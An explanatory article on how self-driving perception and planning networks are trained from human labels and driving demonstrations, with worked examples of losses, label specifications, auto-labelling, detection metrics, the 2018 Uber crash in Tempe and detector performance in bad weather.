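# Training self-driving systems from human labels and from human driving

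## What labels and demonstrations tell a driving system

A self-driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle in place of a human driver. Much of the software now consists of neural networks, which are programs whose output depends on a large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train a network by running it on examples and measuring how far its output is from the desired output. This measurement is called the loss, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce it.

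People supply training examples in two main ways. One is to annotate recordings of traffic, for example by drawing a box around each pedestrian. Each annotation is called a label, and programs now write many labels too. The other is to drive while the car logs its sensor data and the driver's use of the wheel and pedals. A log used as an example to copy is called a demonstration. The driver whose actions the network has to match is called the expert, and the expert can be another program.

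One street scene is enough to compare labels and demonstrations. A car is travelling at 30 km/h down a residential street when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van parked at the kerb ahead.

### From the sensors to the wheel

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical design as a chain of separate modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) produce raw readings, and a localisation step compares them with a map to find the car's position. Perception turns the readings into a description of the scene, such as a stationary van 20 metres ahead and a person at the van's far corner, walking into the road. Prediction forecasts where everything that moves will be over the next several seconds, which in this example puts the person in the car's lane. Planning chooses a path and a speed, here hard braking and perhaps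 a little steering. Control converts the plan into commands to the brakes, throttle and steering.

Training data enter this chain at several points. Labels train perception. The network outputs boxes for a recorded frame, and the loss compares them with the annotator's boxes. Prediction needs less annotation because the recording shows where the person went next. For a long time, engineers wrote rules for planning. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) call rules the most common approach to planning in modular systems, but say they are often ineffective at handling the many situations that can arise on a road.

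Engineers can also train a planner from demonstrations. The policy is the part of the system that turns knowledge of the scene into a planned path or a control command. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to output the expert's action in each recorded situation.

In an end-to-end system, the policy starts from the pixels instead of perception's description of the scene, and developers train everything from the sensor data to the planned path or control command as one network. Chen and colleagues require such a system to be "fully differentiable", meaning that developers can use calculus to trace an error in the final plan back through every stage and correct the weights there. Their argument for this design is that the modules of a classical chain are built for different goals. Engineers tune a detector for its average detection score and a planner for safety and comfort. An average detection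 score gives no extra weight to a pedestrian who is about to enter the lane.

"End-to-end" describes a training strategy, as Dragomir Anguelov of the robotaxi company Waymo pointed out in remarks included in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Developers can train a network as a whole even if it has separate modules and represents recognisable objects between them, so the term covers more than a single opaque network.

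### A fact and an action as training targets

It is tempting to file labels under supervised learning (training on examples that come with the right answer) and driving under something else. But behaviour cloning is supervised learning too. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write it as a search for the weights θ that minimise

(1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ))

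where oᵢ is one of N recorded observations, yᵢ is what the expert did there, π_θ(oᵢ) is the policy's output and L is the loss on that one example. Put an annotator's box in place of yᵢ and a detector in place of π_θ, and the formula describes perception training with no other change. So the difference has to lie in what kind of thing yᵢ is, and in what happens after the network gets it wrong.

A box around a pedestrian is a factual claim about the scene. Someone else can check the same frame, or check whether the lidar returned points from a person-sized object at that spot, and correct the box if it is wrong. Some cases are borderline, such as how much of a half-hidden person the box should cover, but people who disagree can still refer to the scene.

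A demonstration offers no such way to settle which action is right. Suppose the recorded driver slowed to 20 km/h beside the van. Another driver, just as careful, might have moved half a metre towards the middle of the road and slowed less. A third might have stopped. If the recorded driver drove well, the log contains one acceptable action, but it contains nothing about the alternatives. Measuring distance from that one action can give odd results. If the policy outputs 14 km/h or 26 km/h, the squared error is 36 either way, even though the higher speed is more dangerous. Yang and colleagues give a similar case in which two paths are equally far from the expert's, but one involves needless hard braking. Where several actions are right, this type of loss also pulls the output towards their average. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) explains that at a fork in the road, the averaged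 path runs between the lanes.

The log also doesn't record why the driver acted. The driver may have slowed because a pair of feet was visible under the van, because of a speed bump, or out of habit on that street, and the brake pedal trace would look the same in each case. Identifying which feature of the image the action depended on takes many logs in which the possible causes occur separately. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from NVIDIA, lists this limited causal understanding as one cause of brittle behaviour in rare, dangerous situations. To address it, NVIDIA labelled recorded driving with written reasons, each linking a decision to evidence in the scene. The resulting model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that output only trajectories.

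In open-loop training or testing, a system runs on recorded situations, and its output does not change what comes next. If a detector misses a pedestrian in frame 100 of a recording, frame 101 stays the same, and the detector gets another try at the same person. Behaviour cloning also trains in open loop. If the policy fails to brake in frame 100, the logged car still brakes, and frame 101 shows the view from wherever the human driver took it.

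On the road, nobody steps in like that. The system drives in closed loop, which means its own actions determine what its sensors pick up next. The car that failed to brake is now closer to the pedestrian and moving faster than the expert's car was at that moment, and its next camera image is taken from that position. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) likens open-loop simulation to "stepping into a video replay" in which the traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". In closed loop, a small error can bring the car into a situation that the demonstrations hardly cover, where a larger error becomes more likely. This repeating process is called compounding error, and its growth can be estimated.

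Perception errors can also change the images a driving system receives next. In recorded data, a detector's mistakes don't affect the next frame because nothing acts on them. But when a planner relies on the detector in a moving car, the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian the detector misses, and it brakes unnecessarily for one the detector falsely reports. Either mistake changes the next image. Perception errors affect the car's motion through the planner, so their effect is one step less direct than that of policy errors.

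A real accident closely resembled the van scene. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off hours. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation. In a statement quoted by Education Week (2026), Waymo said its technology detected the child immediately and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. By that account, the perception system worked correctly. But even an accurate box around the child doesn't show whether 17 mph was a suitable speed for passing double-parked cars outside a school.

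### Two early networks that steered from images

The idea of steering directly from images dates back to at least the 1980s. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a network that took a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a laser range image and chose among 45 steering directions. The network drove a converted van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon University campus.

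Pomerleau trained the 1989 version of ALVINN on 1,200 computer-generated road images, although later accounts, including NVIDIA's, present ALVINN as a network that learned from recorded human steering. The target for each image was the curvature that would bring the vehicle to the centre of the road seven metres ahead. These targets fall between labels and demonstrations. They are actions, but anyone could check them because they were calculated from a known scene.

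Pomerleau's follow-up paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), trained the network on human driving instead of artificial images. He reported that the artificial images took about six hours of computing to generate, and that a network trained on gentle artificial bends went wrong at a sharp real one. The new network learned while a person drove, with the current camera image as input and the person's current steering as the target. After about five minutes of training at 4 mph, the van could drive itself at up to 20 mph, the most its drive system allowed. Pomerleau had already noted in 1989 that a person who drives well never shows the network how to get back to the middle of the road after a mistake. He dealt with this by adding sideways-shifted copies of each image.

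A quarter of a century later, a team at NVIDIA tried again with far more computing power. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) used about 72 hours of human driving to train a convolutional network, by then the dominant type for image recognition, with some 250,000 weights. Training minimised the mean squared error between the network's steering command and the driver's, or a corrected command for artificially shifted views. Nobody labelled lane markings or road edges, but the early layers learned to respond to the outline of the road. This is still the best short argument for demonstrations, because the steering signal alone taught the network part of what a labeller would have drawn.

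On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. Measuring the share of time can make the system look better than it is. Bojarski and colleagues estimated a similar measure in the simulator by counting each human intervention as six seconds, so ten interventions in ten minutes still gave a score of 90%.

Neither network could have braked for the parked van, because the only driving command either could give was a steering direction. The 2016 network probably would not have swerved either, because the team had trained it only on footage in which the driver was staying in a lane. NVIDIA later suggested that such a network could be used as one layer in a system with more sensors and maps, as well as on its own.

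### How developers train systems now

Copying human driving remains the usual starting point for end-to-end systems. A survey by Yang and colleagues finds that otherwise quite different designs "largely rely on imitation learning". Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common routine of behaviour cloning on logs of good human driving, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the policy acts, often in simulation, and receives rewards for good outcomes. Training sets have grown. KE:SAI's openly published recipe uses about 1,800 hours of public driving data, and KE:SAI puts the training set of NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 at 80,000 hours.

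Many of these systems still use labels. KE:SAI trains its network on object boxes and a segmented overhead view of the scene before any planning starts. The order matters because a policy can reduce its loss by relying on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the expert's action in the data without causing it. One such cue is the car's current speed. Most logged driving is uneventful, so continuing at the same speed is usually close to what the expert did, but a policy that has mainly learned to do this will brake late for a pedestrian. Training perception first teaches the network to represent the scene before it can learn the shortcut.

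Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model in which training signals flow through the whole network, but which also outputs objects and road elements in a fixed, readable form. A separate layer in the car uses these outputs to help check each planned path. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, explained the fast perception module to Understanding AI with the example of an object that appears from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter". Engineers can also compare the module's list of objects with what was really there, a long-standing advantage of labels. Waymo's posts include no measurement of how much the explicit objects add to safety, so the case for them rests on a design argument from a company with extensive driving experience.

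Tesla took the opposite approach. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, acknowledged that the modular approach was much easier to debug, but said that "codifying human values was really difficult". This is a fair point about the limits of labels, because how much room to give a hesitant pedestrian is hard to label in a frame, while ordinary driving contains thousands of examples of people making that judgment.

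Some recent planners are trained without 3D box labels to save money. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner trained instead on scores for the safety, comfort and efficiency of candidate paths. Computing a safety score still requires the positions of other road users, so the scores probably still carry information about the scene.

A few projects don't use human driving as the target. In *DriveZero* (2026), a teacher program learns by reinforcement learning in interactive simulations built from real logs, and a camera-only planner then copies the teacher instead of a human driver. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow* (2026), Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues trained driving agents entirely on synthetic data by having them drive among one another in simulation. The agents came close to the best published results on standard planning benchmarks.

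## Labelling the scene and training perception on it

Before annotators can draw boxes around pedestrians, someone has to decide what counts as a pedestrian and where each box should end. The label specification records these decisions. A perception network learns the distinctions in its labels, so if the specification leaves something out, the car may not respond to it.

### Writing the specification

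Few developers publish the guidelines they give annotators. Ma, Hua and Kong noted in *AutoExpert* (2025) that, among the established lidar datasets, only nuScenes and PandaSet had released their official guidelines. *Mixed Signals* (2025), which presents a newer lidar dataset recorded from three vehicles and a roadside unit, also reproduces its annotators' instructions in full.

That document has ten classes. Annotators draw a cuboid, or three-dimensional box, around each object, and the box can be slightly larger than the object. The box includes side mirrors but not antennas. A bicycle's box includes the rider, and a single box covers a pedestrian and their stroller. If an object is clear only in the camera image, it needs at least ten lidar points to get a box. A car keeps the same identification number when it reappears from behind a bus.

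Other teams draw boxes differently. In an example from Kognic's *Annotation Instructions*, the help pages of an annotation platform, the car's box excludes the side mirrors. In the dataset described on Waymo's *Perception* page, camera boxes cover only the visible part of an object, while *Mixed Signals* annotators estimate an object's full size. Any of these conventions can work if everyone follows it. But a planner that passes a parked van with 30 centimetres to spare must account for whether the box includes the mirror.

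A separate class is worth having when the car should expect the objects in it to behave differently from those in other classes. Guidelines published in Autonomous Vehicle International call for cyclists to have their own class because they move differently from pedestrians and scooter users.

Even a careful team can write labelling rules that conflict. One *Mixed Signals* rule has annotators leave unclear objects unlabelled, but another has them use an "unsure" category. The published definitions group mopeds with motorcycles, while the annotators' instructions group them with personal mobility vehicles. The table for edge cases is empty, so annotators have no rule for labelling a person walking beside a bicycle.

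Practitioners describe the same problem. For *RE for AI in Practice*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) held 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations. In 16 of the interviews, people described gaps in how the labelling rules covered edge cases, such as whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Teams often revise the rules after annotators run into such a gap, so one dataset ends up with batches labelled under different rules. One interviewee's team couldn't trace which version of the annotations had caused which problem. The interviewees' remedies include testing the rules on a small batch first and recording which version each batch followed.

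Some interviewees also gave figures for the pressure they work under. One described a cut in manual checks from 10% of labels to 5%, and another said that rework often takes three times the original effort. These are individual recollections from deliberately selected experts, so they indicate what practitioners worry about but can't serve as error rates. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), from the same interview project, lists 18 recurring error types. Several are organisational, such as annotators not knowing what a label is for.

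### Boxes, tracks and review

*nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the nuScenes driving dataset was made. The dataset contains 1,000 short scenes from Boston and Singapore. The team selected two frames per second from each recording. Annotators at the labelling company Scale AI drew a box around every object in these frames and recorded its class (one of 23), attributes such as pose, and an identifier that stays the same from frame to frame.

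Boxes that share an identifier form a track. Tracks save work because a person can draw some of the boxes and software can fill in the ones between them. Prediction also needs tracks, because a single box gives an object's position but not its speed. ASAM, a standards body, lists keeping an object's identity through time as a requirement for OpenLABEL, its common label format.

The team deleted boxes that contained no lidar or radar points, assuming that the objects were hidden or far away. This is sensible for a lidar detector, but it leaves a bias against cameras. The remaining boxes include objects that lidar or radar detected but no camera could see, and a camera-only detector scores lower for missing them.

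Scale AI ran several rounds of checks without documenting them. The nuScenes team then checked the size and class of every track and the position and orientation of every box. Since it's easy to lose the overview in an interactive editor, they also rendered each scene as a video and found several missing objects by watching them. They used semi-automated checks to look for boxes of unusual size and vehicles whose front was marked on a long side.

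Some errors come from the sensor and are easy to overlook in review. A typical spinning lidar takes a tenth of a second to sweep the full circle, and a car at 90 km/h moves 2.5 metres in that time. Two lidars can therefore record the same car in two places. In such cases, *Mixed Signals* annotators fit the box to one sensor's points and ignore the rest. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) documents boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place in two public datasets, Argoverse 2 and MAN TruckScenes, and a proprietary one. Fast-moving objects had the worst errors. The paper's correction method moves the boxes onto physically possible paths that fit the sensor data.

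### Automatic labels from later frames

A network in the car has to recognise a pedestrian from what the sensors have recorded so far, but a labelling program that runs after the drive can use the whole recording. If only the pedestrian's shoulder shows beside a van in frame 100, but she is in full view in frame 130, the program can use her height and walking path to place a box around her in frame 100.

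Qi, Zhou and colleagues at Waymo built an early automatic labelling system and reported in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences* (2021) that its labels were on a par with human ones in a comparison study. Current systems mostly follow the same steps: detect objects in each frame, link the detections into tracks, then refine each box using its whole track. According to *A Differentiable Optimization Framework for Registering Sequential Bounding Boxes* (2026), a later system called CTRL surpassed human annotation accuracy on Waymo's public data.

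*MotionSync* (2026), from Qualcomm, measures how much the later frames contribute. Its tracker first runs on past frames only, as it would in the car. A second pass over the stored tracks then smooths position, size and heading, fills gaps where the motion is physically plausible, and removes tracks that probably don't belong to a real object. Qualcomm trained a detector on 25% of the human labels for Waymo's data plus automatic labels. The detector reached 96.9% of the mean average precision (a detection score out of 100) it achieved with all the human labels. With 10% of the human labels, the second pass raised the score by 3.3 points.

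An average over object classes can hide the loss of an entire class. *Auto-Labelling-Based Domain Transfer for 3D Object Detection on a Bicycle-Mounted LiDAR Platform* (2026) points out that the labelling framework MS3D++ discards cyclists during refinement, and uses a modified version that keeps them. A detector trained on the unmodified output would learn from scenes in which cyclists are treated as background.

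Automatic labelling would save little work if people had to check every label. *4DLidarOpen* (2026) has about 35 minutes of human-annotated training data and almost 11 hours of automatically labelled data, with nearly 23 million boxes. Many projects combine human and automatic labelling. For *TruckDrive* (2026), a highway dataset, people selected the more complex scenes and drew the first boxes, and software then smoothed them and filled short gaps.

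Asking people to approve an existing answer can also affect what they report. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) compared annotators who saw a proposed class with others who saw none. On Cityscapes, a dataset of street images, seeing the proposal made annotators about 6 percentage points more likely to choose that class. On KITTI, an older driving dataset, it did not make them more likely to choose it. The proposals came from other annotators, but people reviewing a model's output may well be influenced in the same way.

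### Class weights and ignored regions in the loss

For each object, a detector outputs a box and a probability for every class. The usual loss for the class is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the labelled class. If the label is "pedestrian" and the detector gave that class a probability of 0.7, the loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. If it gave 0.05, the loss is 3.0. Training adjusts the network's score for "pedestrian" in proportion to 1 minus the probability, so the correction is about three times as strong at 0.05 as at 0.7.

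A second term measures the error in the predicted box. It can be a regression loss, which adds up errors in position, size and heading, or an overlap loss. Suppose the labelled box in a camera image is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the right. The two boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so their overlap is 3,000/5,000, or 0.6. The overlap loss is 1 minus that, or 0.4.

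Put together, the objective is

L = Σ mᵢ [ −w(cᵢ) ln pᵢ(cᵢ) + λBᵢ ]

where cᵢ is the labelled class of example i, pᵢ(cᵢ) is the probability the detector gave it, Bᵢ is the box loss (zero for background) and λ sets how much box accuracy counts. The class weight w(cᵢ) and the mask mᵢ, which is either 1 or 0, look like technical settings. A developer uses them to decide which errors matter on the road.

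The *data card nuScenes*, a summary of the dataset, lists 503 labels for people in wheelchairs and 97,959 for traffic cones. If all labels have equal weight and the same average loss, cones contribute about 195 times as much to the total training loss. A developer could multiply the wheelchair loss by 195 to even this out, but the detector would then probably also report more wheelchairs that aren't there, and the car would brake for some of them. The dataset doesn't show how many needless stops are acceptable for one more wheelchair found, which is a question about safety and traffic.

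A benchmark can also drop an annotated class altogether. Annotators labelled animals, debris and ambulances for *nuScenes* (2020), but its detection task maps all three to "void". A detector trained on the benchmark's class list therefore has no output for debris. *TruckDrive* merges 85 annotated classes into 9 main categories. Merging gives each category more examples, but a detector trained on the 9 can't distinguish between classes merged into the same category.

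The mask switches the loss off in chosen regions. Waymo's dataset marks "No Label Zones", such as the opposite side of a highway, where annotators drew nothing. Without a mask, training treats everything unlabelled as background. Suppose an annotator overlooked a pedestrian and the detector gives her a probability of 0.95, leaving 0.05 for background. The loss is again 3.0, the same as for giving a labelled pedestrian a probability of only 0.05, and the update makes the network less likely to detect her next time. Masking the region removes this penalty, but the network then learns nothing from the region, including any real hazards there.

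Developers can also apply the mask to single classes. Ma and colleagues trained on images that annotators had labelled for only one class each. A picture chosen for its police officer might contain unlabelled cars, so the loss excluded the car class for that picture.

### The collision in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

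According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Uber's perception software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and it used the class to forecast the object's path. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. It treated "other" objects as stationary. It assumed no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software made the new forecast without using the object's earlier positions.

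| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
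| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected her for 5.6 seconds but never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB explained that she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Each time the system changed her classification, it also lost the record of sideways movement that should have revealed her path.

The car still had time to stop 2.6 seconds before impact, when it was about 48 metres from the point of collision. Based on the NTSB's figures for its speed and for Uber's braking limits, it needed about 42 metres if it began braking at once. By 1.2 seconds, when the software predicted a collision, the car could no longer stop within those limits. The software then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber had designed in because it was worried about false alarms. After that the software planned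 only a gradual slowdown, because the design ruled out maximum braking when a collision was unavoidable, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

The crash had causes besides the class list. The NTSB named the safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Volvo's emergency braking system was off while Uber's system drove. In Volvo's simulations, the braking system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

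A class for people pushing bicycles might have made the labels steadier, but it would have helped only if the forecasting rules allowed such a person to cross the road. Keeping the pedestrian's earlier positions might have been enough, even with the wrong class. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber made this change and others after the crash, and told the NTSB that the new software would have identified her correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. Specification writers therefore need to know what the planner does with each class and when the class changes from one frame to the next.

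### Measuring errors and disagreement

Labels can miss many visible objects. Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated four image datasets, including KITTI and Cityscapes. Annotators marked every object they could find, and others added any that were missing. Other annotators drew boxes, and then at least 11 people chose a class for each object. To compare the original and new labels, experts checked 600 KITTI images and 500 Cityscapes images for visible objects that each set had missed. In KITTI, the original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects and the new ones missed 11.6%. In Cityscapes, the original labels missed 11.1% and the new ones missed 3.8%.

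The KITTI figure sounds worse than it is. It includes objects in regions that the dataset's makers had deliberately marked as "don't care", and many of the missing objects are small. Penquitt and colleagues also counted only errors involving objects at least 40 pixels high on whose class the annotators largely agreed. These are shares of the original number of labels:

| Dataset | Missing box | Misplaced box | Wrong class |
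| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Cityscapes | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

That is still thousands of errors, and an object 40 pixels high can be a pedestrian the car will reach in a few seconds.

The choice of labels greatly affected detectors' scores. YOLOv8-L, a common detector trained on the original KITTI labels, fell from 74.7 to 26.7 in average precision when the team scored it against the new ones. Grounding DINO, which finds objects from a text description, rose from 29.2 to 39.4. Penquitt and colleagues conclude that rankings remain largely stable across the datasets, but on KITTI Grounding DINO went from fourth place to first. This is likely because the detectors trained on KITTI had learned to ignore the kinds of objects its labels left out. The team re-scored detectors trained on the old labels, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a detector would gain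 from training on the corrected ones.

Annotators sometimes disagree because the image doesn't settle what an object is. Even when experts considered the class of a KITTI object clear, annotators gave that class an average probability of only 0.74. A developer can keep this information by training on the spread of answers. If 8 of 11 people chose "pedestrian" and 3 chose "cyclist", the loss is the average of −ln p over the 11 answers, where p is the probability the detector gives to each answer. A detector that gives "pedestrian" 0.99 and "cyclist" 0.01 has a loss of 1.26, while one that matches the annotators' split has a loss of 0.59. Training on such labels made detectors' probabilities slightly more realistic in early experiments by Penquitt and colleagues. The uncertainty could be useful for planning, since a careful driver also slows down when it's unclear what is at the kerb.

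Finding the errors without re-annotating everything is hard. *AutoVDC* (2025) describes a search with vision-language models (networks that handle both images and text) that found 39 wrong annotations in KITTI's test set. These were misplaced boxes, wrong classes and boxes for objects the camera couldn't see. Checking existing boxes can't reveal objects that were never boxed, which are the most common error in Penquitt and colleagues' full count. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, 2025) found that even the best search methods missed up to 66% of the errors in KITTI's pedestrian labels. In the 2026 comparison, three specialised methods did worse than having people review the detector's "false" detections, starting with the most confident. On Cityscapes, this simple method found 44% of the errors, and 28% of its suggestions were right.

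### What self-supervised models save

A newer way to reduce the number of labels needed is to start from a network that already represents images well. Self-supervised training produces such a network from unlabelled images, for example by having it predict hidden parts of a picture. To do this well, the network has to learn about edges, surfaces and the shapes of whole objects. Developers then need labels only to train it to connect those features to classes and boxes, which usually takes far fewer labelled examples than training from scratch.

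Developers can also use large pretrained vision models to label data. *ALISE* (2025) labels lidar points without human annotation by transferring such a model's output from camera images. A single frame is noisy, so the method aligns the points from neighbouring frames and takes a vote on each label.

A model that can separate a person and a bicycle from the road still needs a rule for whether they are one object or two. Under the nuScenes guidelines, a bicycle's box includes its rider. General-purpose models have mostly learned the everyday meaning of "bicycle", which leaves the rider out. Ma and colleagues tested such models by giving them the nuScenes guidelines' descriptions of 18 classes and four to eight example images per class, but no 3D labels. Their improved method raised mean average precision from 12.1 to 25.4.

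Models have improved since then and would probably score higher. A better model can follow the definition of a class more closely, but someone still has to write that definition. For example, whether a construction worker in the road should be in a different class from other pedestrians depends on whether the car is supposed to obey the worker's hand signals.

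## Measuring where perception can be relied on

Developers test a detector on labelled recordings that it was not trained on. The test usually produces a single score between 0 and 1. That score averages over many errors, some of which matter far more on the road than others.

### From boxes to average precision

A test program compares each detected box with the labelled boxes and counts the detection as correct if the class matches and the boxes overlap enough. Many benchmarks require an overlap (shared area divided by total area) of at least 0.5. A given position error reduces the overlap more for a small object than for a large one. Seen from above, a pedestrian's box might be 0.6 metres wide. If the detector places it 0.3 metres to one side, the overlap is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33, and the program records both a false detection and a missed pedestrian. The same error along the length of a 4.5-metre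 car leaves an overlap of 0.88. The nuScenes benchmark avoids this problem by using the distance between the centres of the boxes instead.

Precision is the share of detections that are correct. Recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. Both depend on the confidence threshold, the lowest confidence at which a detection counts. Suppose a test set has five pedestrians and the detector reports six boxes, listed here from most to least confident:

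| Confidence | Detection | Precision so far | Recall so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | Correct | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | Correct | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | False | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | Correct | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.55 | False | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | Correct | 0.67 | 0.8 |

Average precision is the sum of the precision at each correct detection, divided by the number of pedestrians. The pedestrian the detector never found adds zero to the sum: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0.67 + 0)/5 = 0.68. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the precision values. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision over all classes.

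Average precision summarizes a detector's performance across all confidence thresholds, but a car uses only one at a time. At a threshold of 0.6, this detector passes three real pedestrians and one false detection to the planner, and misses two people. At 0.3, it finds a fourth person but also reports a second false detection, which may make the car brake.

Recall falls by the same amount whether the detector misses someone on the far pavement 60 metres away or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Rare, dangerous cases therefore hardly affect the score in a large test set. If 20 of 10,000 labelled pedestrians are children coming out between parked cars, a detector that misses all 20 can still reach a recall of 99.8%.

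### Weighting errors by their consequences

One simple improvement is to give near objects more weight. With a weight of 1/distance, missing a person at 10 metres counts six times as much as missing one at 60 metres. But a person in the lane and a person on the pavement beside it get the same weight if they are equally far away.

Time to collision is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car at 30 km/h covers 8.3 metres per second, so it will reach a person standing in its lane 15 metres ahead in 1.8 seconds. For a person standing on the pavement, the time to collision is infinite. This is a weakness of the measure, because a child at the kerb gets no weight until they step into the road.

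Engineers can also measure how much a detection error changes the planned path. They run the planner twice on the same recorded moment, once with the labelled boxes and once with the detector's boxes. Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian. With the labelled boxes, the planner has the car brake at 4 metres per second squared and stop after 8.7 metres, about 6 metres short of her. With the detector's boxes, it has the car keep its speed and travel 16.7 metres in two seconds. The plans end up 8 metres apart, and the second would hit her. If the detector instead misses someone on the far pavement, the two plans may be identical.

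The result holds only for the planner in the test. If that planner ignores people at the kerb, a detector that misses them can still get a perfect score. Engineers therefore still need to measure recall by class and distance, which doesn't depend on the planner.

### Misses that come together

A driving system gets many chances to detect the same person, so an occasional missed frame may be harmless. Suppose a detector misses 1% of the frames in which a pedestrian is visible, and each pedestrian is in view for 30 frames, or three seconds at ten frames per second. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing a pedestrian in all 30 frames is 0.01³⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰, which is effectively zero.

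Now suppose the detector never recognises one kind of pedestrian, who makes up 1% of encounters, but finds everyone else in every frame. Its recall is still 99%, but in 10,000 encounters it misses 100 people from the first frame to the last.

Real detectors fall in between, and even moderate clustering of misses greatly raises the chance of missing every frame. Suppose the overall miss rate stays at 1%, but after one missed frame the detector has a 95% chance of missing the next. The probability of missing all 30 frames is then 0.01 × 0.95²⁹, or about 1 in 440.

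Testers therefore have to count encounters as well as frames, and record the longest gap in detection in each encounter. If a detector finds every pedestrian in n independent encounters, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of complete misses is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 encounters without a complete miss. At 30 frames per encounter, that is 900,000 frames, and treating them as independent would overstate the evidence thirtyfold.

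If a camera detector and a backup lidar detector each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters. If both were trained on labels that left out the same kind of pedestrian, they can miss the same people, and the lidar adds much less protection.

### Night, rain and a different camera

Misses tend to cluster when conditions differ from those in the training data. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, tested this kind of distribution shift with five camera detectors. They trained on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American dataset. They then tested the detectors, without further training, on fog, rain, snow and night images from ACDC, a Swiss dataset. The most accurate detector, YOLO11m, had these average precisions at an overlap of 0.5:

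| Class | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Person | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Truck | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Bus | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Mean | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

In fog, the mean didn't fall, although the score for people fell by 10%. Higher scores for trucks and buses offset that drop, but the fog images contain only 23 buses.

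The 54% fall at night also needs careful interpretation, since the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Averaged over cars and people alone, the fall is 27%, which is still serious. Recall for people dropped from 0.55 to 0.36, so the detector missed nearly two-thirds of the labelled people in the night images. Even by day it missed almost half, probably including many small, distant figures.

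Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses to weather and light, but the test images also come from another country and another camera. Swiss buses, for example, may look different from the American ones the network was trained on. The study has no clear-day Swiss images for comparison, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from the change of country.

The study's robustness ranking can also mislead. It puts Faster R-CNN, an older detector, first for keeping 80% of its clear-weather score, compared with 75% for YOLO11m, but YOLO11m scored higher in every condition. The training set deliberately left out bad weather and darkness, so the figures measure how much a detector's score drops in conditions missing from its training data. A developer who also trains on night scenes should see a much smaller drop.

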